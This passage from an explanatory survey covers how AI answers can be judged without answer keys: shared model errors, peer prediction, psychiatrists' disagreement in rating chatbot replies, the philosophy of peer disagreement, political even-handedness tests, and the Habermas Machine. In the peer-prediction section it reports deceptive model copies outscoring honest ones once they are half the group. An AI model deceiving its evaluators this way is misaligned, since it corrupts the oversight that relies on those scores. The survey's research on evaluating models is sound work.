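The most common objection to all these methods is that models can agree because they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on a large collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree on their errors more often. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87%. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

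Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much of this anyone can detect without an answer key. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With error rates of 20%, this is 4% if the errors are independent and 8.8% if the correlation is 0.3.

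Some shared errors can be found by checking for contradictions. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also accept "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake. The share of such pairs gives a minimum for the rate of shared error, and Gorbett and colleagues proved that no higher minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions. The check misses the error if both models accept only "61 is larger than 72", because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

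In tests of 15 open models, actual error was much higher than detectable error. On the worst dataset, 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 11%. Choosing models from different developers helped little. It lowered the correlation between errors, but the rate of shared error changed by less than one percentage point, and in one comparison it rose. Choosing more accurate models helped more than choosing more varied ones.

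The objection applies fully to CCS, since a consistent mistake satisfies its formula perfectly. ICM's results on TruthfulQA partly answer it. Many people get the questions in TruthfulQA wrong because of popular misconceptions, but ICM still reached 90.9%, probably because the model's training data contained both the misconceptions and their corrections. Where the model is mistaken, mutual predictability will tend to reinforce the mistake. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels were better for training than labels with the same number of random errors, and suggested that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding more closely. The remaining errors may therefore be the ones the model makes most consistently.

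Peer prediction improves on majority voting because it rewards useful information rather than agreement. Qiu and colleagues found that it still favoured honest models when the participants came from different model families and when half of them were deceptive, but the result depended on how strong the expert was. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert of similar size, the deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half the group. With a much weaker expert, honesty still had the advantage in most comparisons, even against a deceptive majority. The theorems also guarantee only that participants will report what they believe. If every model holds the same false belief, such as that the aether exists, each one's answer will still help to predict the others'.

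Easy-to-hard training has the advantage that its labels come from outside the models. If people know that a popular belief is false, they can include it in the training questions and teach the model not to rely on popularity. It is unclear how far this protection extends. Gorbett and colleagues used labelled claims to train a detector for mistakes that two models share. When shown one shared mistake and one true claim that both models had accepted, the detector picked out the mistake about 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones.

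Because these methods can fail without anyone noticing, Canavan and colleagues recommend testing them on datasets that contain the expected difficulties but still have known answers. If the difficulty is a mistake that models share, the dataset needs questions that most models confidently get wrong, where an experiment or a machine-checked proof has already shown the error.

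## Judging answers on which reasonable people disagree

Every method so far needs questions with known right answers, if only to test whether it works. But on some questions, experts keep disagreeing even after training together. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this among psychiatrists marking models' answers about mental health.

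The researchers wrote messages from imaginary people with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, potential harm and how clearly the model stated its limits. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

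Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between the markers or chance. The overall figure was 0.27, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Single factors ranged from 0.09 for stating limits to 0.30 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks raised the overall figure only to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to people with ADHD.

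In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their marks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was the most lenient of the three. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about safe answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model has no access to. Expert C also gave high marks for stating limits only if the response included a reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, while Expert A thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to be a therapist. For stating limits, A's average mark was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

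Some of this disagreement may matter less for training than it appears from the figures. If one marker is stricter than another but both put the responses in the same order, the difference in strictness lowers this kind of correlation, yet both would make the same choices in the pairwise comparisons that train a reward model. For stating limits, C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses and to 96% of those that A gave a 4, which shows that C had a higher standard, not that C preferred the responses A disliked.

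### Would more discussion settle it?

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which the experts discuss each disputed case until they agree on a mark. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would work here, because the psychiatrists had already practised together and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. Expert C understood the instructions, so agreeing with Expert A would mean giving up a professional standard. They also argue that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find, whereas Expert B said that "there's no blood test for a good response."

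But some of the disagreement is still error. B's worry about cold answers is partly a prediction about what users do, and a trial could test it by following people who received different responses. It could also show whether C's reminders reduce dependence on chatbots or drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. The psychiatrists might still disagree about how much dependence is acceptable in exchange for reaching more people, which no trial would settle.

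The interviews also don't show how much of the variation in marks came from the psychiatrists' principles. Each psychiatrist marked each response only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same mark again. A psychiatrist might give a response 2 one day and 4 another, and still offer coherent reasons for either mark. With only three raters, it is also hard to distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits.

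### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers ask a related question about individuals who are epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. If two peers reach opposite conclusions, should each become less confident on learning that the other disagrees?

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people should become less confident in an answer when someone equally reliable disagrees. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Until they check, neither has good reason to favour their own figure. Christensen adds that each friend should judge the other's reliability independently of the calculation in dispute. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a peer by saying, "I got $43, so you must have made a mistake."

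Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a more exact rule. On discovering a disagreement, people should be as confident in their own answer as they would have expected to be beforehand if they had imagined disagreeing in those circumstances. For two equally reliable people and a yes-or-no question, this means 50%. If a model is right 90% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right when they disagree is

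$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx 0.69$$

So the model should still favour its own answer, but with much less confidence.

Thomas Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, objects that averaging peers' estimates gives too little weight to the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and a peer misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the first person has to give up a correct judgement because of the other's mistake. Kelly thinks the first person may keep the 20% estimate. He later accepted that other people's opinions are evidence too, and that enough of them can outweigh one's own reading.

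Political and moral disputes don't fit either account neatly. Elga imagines two friends who disagree about abortion and many connected questions. Each has reason to think the other is usually wrong on such matters, so neither counts the other as a peer, and Elga's rule doesn't require them to move their beliefs halfway toward each other's. People therefore don't have to abandon every controversial belief, but they can also easily dismiss their opponents. Christensen's requirement of an independent assessment makes that harder.

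Christensen and Elga's position favours a model reporting that equally informed people disagree and lowering its confidence to match. Kelly's position allows the model to state a view, provided it has interpreted the evidence correctly. But a judge who can't assess the evidence can't tell whether a confident model has interpreted it correctly. If the judge rewards every model that maintains its view, training will also reward the ones that misinterpret the evidence. A model can both report the disagreement and state which side it finds more convincing and why.

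Reporting how people split on a question is different from reporting the probability that an answer is right. Suppose 100 people answer a factual question, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. If each is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the odds that the answer is yes are $(0.6/0.4)^{20}$, or about 3,300 to one. But if the 100 people are repeating only five independent opinions, three for yes and two for no, the odds are just 1.5 to one, a probability of 60%. So the same 60/40 split can justify near-certainty or serious doubt. If the question is what is fair, and the two sides start from different values, the split may not justify any probability.

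### Six things a judge could reward

Suppose the question is whether a particular wealth tax is fair, and 60 out of 100 informed people say yes after considering the same evidence. A developer who wants to train a model on such questions has to decide what the judge should reward. There are at least six options:

| What the judge rewards | An answer that scores well | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
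| The majority's answer | "Yes, it is fair" | The other 40 people and their reasons |
| An expert panel's answer | Whatever most of the panel thinks | Everyone who isn't on the panel |
| The spread of opinion | "About 60% say yes and 40% say no" | Whether either side has made a mistake |
| Equal treatment of opposing requests | Equally good help with the case for and the case against | How many people hold each view, and whether their claims are true |
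| A statement that opposing groups endorse | "Any such tax should spare ordinary savings" | An answer to the original question |
| Sound procedure | A yes or a no that sets out its evidence and assumptions | Which of the two answers is better |

Rewarding the majority's answer can also turn a modest lead into near-unanimity, as in the earlier example of contractors split 70/30.

A small panel can differ from the majority by chance. If a developer picks five of the 100 people at random, most of the panel will say no about 31% of the time. A larger random panel would match the majority more often, and a hand-picked one could favour either side. An economist can help estimate how much money the tax would raise, but has no special authority on whether it is fair.

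A developer could reward a model for reporting the spread of opinion accurately by picking one person at random for each answer and calculating a Brier score for the model's percentage against that person's view. If 60% of people hold a view, an estimate of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, where lower is better. A model that always reports an even split gets 0.25, which is barely worse, while one that reports full agreement gets 0.40. This scoring discourages false certainty but does little to reward finding out what people think. Comparing the model's percentage directly with a survey would work better.

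Jafari and colleagues recommend recording more than a percentage. They suggest that experts state their approach before marking, so that a developer can see how a safety-first psychiatrist and an engagement-focused one each rate the same response. The developer of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to the approach that suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this so easily, because they don't know who will use it next.

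### Equal treatment of opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automatic test of whether a model treats opposing political views alike. The test sends the model two requests on the same subject from opposite sides, for example to write a persuasive essay for a wealth tax and another against it. There are 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include arguments, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A second model then checks three things:

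- Even-handedness: whether both responses are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
- Opposing perspectives: whether the responses acknowledge counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't entirely comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models with standing instructions to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without them.

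Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. On individual pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Judging whether two responses are equally helpful therefore requires deciding what counts as help.

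Newer models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user of something. The test changed slightly between versions, so exact comparisons over time are unreliable, and with scores this high it is no longer much use for telling good models apart.

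A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.1, but it acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its responses, compared with 46% for Opus. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, although their even-handedness scores were within about a percentage point. The right rate isn't obvious, because someone who asks for help with a debate speech against the tax may not want a paragraph in its favour.

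Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Its test mostly covers American politics, evaluates single replies and weights every topic equally. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead uses realistic ChatGPT conversations and scores them for several kinds of bias that its researchers had observed in models. A model could treat a pair of opposing essay requests identically and still express its own opinion in an ordinary conversation.

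### Statements that both sides endorse

Equal treatment leaves the two sides where they were. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that looks for something they can agree on. They called it the Habermas Machine, and it works like this:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
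2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, a reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements.
5. Participants rank the statements, write criticisms of the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the machine, reports that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

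The election picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, with a further rule for when there isn't one. This doesn't always produce a compromise. Suppose three of five people favour a wealth tax and two oppose it. Statement A supports the tax, B opposes it, and C proposes better enforcement of existing taxes first. The supporters rank the statements A, C, B, and the opponents rank them B, C, A. A beats both others by three votes to two and wins, although two people like it least. But if just one supporter prefers C to A, C beats both others and wins.

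Other voting rules would give different results. Suppose the three supporters give A 10 points and the opponents give it none, while everyone gives C 5 points. A has the higher average (6 against 5), but C would win under a rule based only on the least satisfied person's score. An earlier version of the machine used rules of both kinds. Whoever chooses the rule therefore decides how much protection a minority gets, and can do so without considering wealth taxes at all.

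In its first statements, the real machine weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, but after people sent in criticisms, it gave the minority too much weight. The essay also warns that the reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Their predicted votes would then be less accurate than everyone else's, even if the election counted all votes fairly.

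Agreement has limits as a target for training. A model could learn to write vague statements because they offend the fewest people. Critiques and competing drafts make this less likely, since participants said they found the statements informative, but participants judged the statements against their own opinions, not the facts. A group that shares a mistake can easily endorse a statement that repeats it. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. People who argue face to face may come to understand each other, which reading an agreed statement doesn't guarantee.

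### Rules for reaching an answer

A judge could instead look at how the model reached its answer. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes written rules for how models assess arguments and express confidence. It distinguishes a "Platonic" approach, which sets one standard of correct reasoning and ignores who is speaking, from a "Liberal" one (not in the party-political sense), which protects the conditions for people to reason together. A rule passes Loi's test if nobody who wants shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it.

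His evidence is that models often react to the name attached to an argument. In one experiment, GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. The model can't just have preferred one group, because a civil rights argument got nearly equal ratings under the same two names, 0.74 and 0.72. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 marked down a German Social Democrat for departing from her party's usual position on government debt, but in another conversation marked up a Free Democrat for doing the same.

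Loi still allows models to consider sources. If a business association supports a wealth tax that its members would have to pay, that may be evidence that the case for the tax is strong, but it may not be if the attribution is false or the association gains something in return. He wants the model to separate three questions: whether the argument is good, whether the source is reliable, and whether the source really said it. Doubt about whether the source said it is no reason to rate the argument lower.

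Loi's eight principles also require models to show their reasons, say where their claims come from, respond to challenges, change their positions for good reasons but not under mere pressure, and describe opposing views fairly. Two models could follow all of them and still disagree about the tax, which Loi considers acceptable. But he hasn't yet turned the principles into tests that a judge could apply, and people may disagree about whether a given description of their opponents is fair.

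*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) tested a narrower idea at Reddit, on decisions to remove or approve posts. Developers usually score such decisions by comparing them with what human moderators did. The study instead had a model check whether the written rules could support each decision. The model classed the decision as clearly supported, arguably supported or indefensible, and recorded whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.

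In a sample that included many contested cases, the moderation model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The rules could support the model's decision in 81% of these disagreements, all of which ordinary scoring would have counted as errors. In about 6% of all cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the rules couldn't support.

More detailed rules removed some of the ambiguity. O'Herlihy and Català checked about 37,000 decisions from the community r/AskReddit three times, using more detailed rules each time. With only the titles of the rules, 18.2% could have gone either way. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with examples and exceptions reduced it to 7.4%. Reddit leaves some rules loose on purpose, so that moderators can deal with situations nobody foresaw. The researchers therefore propose automating decisions only in communities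 where the rules are usually clear, and leaving decisions in other communities to people.

But defensibility may be too easy a target. Even with only the titles, the rules could support 97.4% of the r/AskReddit decisions. Most rules forbid something, so a model can defend approving a post by finding no clear violation. The checker was also a language model, and people's ratings of 30 cases correlated only 0.66 with its verdicts. In training, two opposite decisions would earn the same reward if the rules permitted both, so the model would learn to stay within the rules but not which permitted decision is wiser.

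A Reddit community can write its own rules and expect its moderators to follow them, but no one has the authority to decide for everyone what counts as a fair tax. Rules for answers about the wealth tax can still require the model to state which idea of fairness it is using and to apply it consistently.

### A disputed fact and a question of fairness

The mask claim and the wealth tax pose opposite problems for these targets. The mask claim has a right answer, even though the argument about masks became political. Suppose 60% of survey respondents wrongly believe that cloth masks block aerosols as well as surgical masks do.

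When the majority is wrong, a judge who rewards its answer trains the model to say something false. Reporting the 60/40 split describes opinion accurately, but a reader may conclude that the science is undecided. A statement that both sides endorse, such as "a mask should fit well", is true but doesn't tell the reader which mask to buy. A panel of aerosol scientists would do better than all three approaches, provided they were chosen for their knowledge of aerosols and not for their politics.

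Equal treatment could mislead readers about cloth masks, because the evidence isn't equally strong on both sides. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two responses offer similarly strong evidence, and a model could make the evidence look equal only by inventing studies, choosing unusual ones or leaving out good ones. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate aim and asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". But none of the three scores measures accuracy, so a developer who trained on them would need a separate check for it.

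Written rules can handle the mask claim if they require the model to match its confidence to the evidence. A rule that only requires it to describe both sides respectfully would allow false balance. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model that follows this too literally might state a true claim about masks vaguely if readers associate that claim with one party.

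Most of these results reverse when the question is whether a wealth tax is fair. The majority's answer and the panel's answer are then misleading because they present a choice of values as a finding. A model that tells everyone "yes, it is fair" gives the 40% who disagree no reason to change their minds and doesn't explain their objections. Reporting the spread of opinion is useful, since nobody will mistake it for a scientific finding if the model explains what people disagree about. Equal treatment also works well, because the model can help each side make its case without anyone pretending that a false claim is true.

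A developer could therefore use different targets for different parts of the same answer. A judge could score an estimate of tax revenue against later receipts, check the description of each moral position with people who hold it, and give no extra marks for a verdict either way. While respecting people's values, the model should still be able to say that one of their arguments is inconsistent or relies on a false figure.

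Someone still has to decide which parts are factual and which are settled. They may class a claim as settled when it is wrong, as physicists in 1880 would have done with the aether, or as open when it is well established, because a determined lobby has made it look controversial. Kelly's side of the peer disagreement debate applies here, since a dispute is some evidence that a question is open but can't replace looking at the evidence on the question itself.

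### Who chooses the panel and the rules

Each of these targets gives power to whoever sets it up. Jafari and colleagues point out that a panel of psychiatrists leaves out patients, carers and community health workers, who may want different things from a chatbot. Including them would probably increase disagreement on the panel. But leaving them out only determines whose answer the model learns, and the question remains just as contested.

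Public consultation is one way to share that power. The essay on the Habermas Machine gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. An earlier system for allocating kidneys considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life, and people objected that it might discriminate against the elderly or ignore urgent cases. After rounds of consultation with patients, experts and advocates, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

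Companies currently make most of these choices themselves and sometimes ask outsiders for advice. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations. Outside reviewers can notice assumptions that a company's staff share, but the company still picks the reviewers and decides what to do with their advice.

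Governments have also begun to set rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models must answer factual questions accurately, admit uncertainty, and not favour partisan views unless the user asks for them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to write the two principles into their purchasing policies. The order doesn't apply to models sold to the public, and a later president could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

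The two requirements are compatible on the mask claim if neutrality means following the evidence, but they conflict if it means giving both sides equal support. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters of the order see this as removing a bias that developers built in, while critics see it as the government imposing its own. A company could cite a high even-handedness score as evidence of neutrality, but it would need a different test, with answers that someone has checked, to show that its model is truthful.
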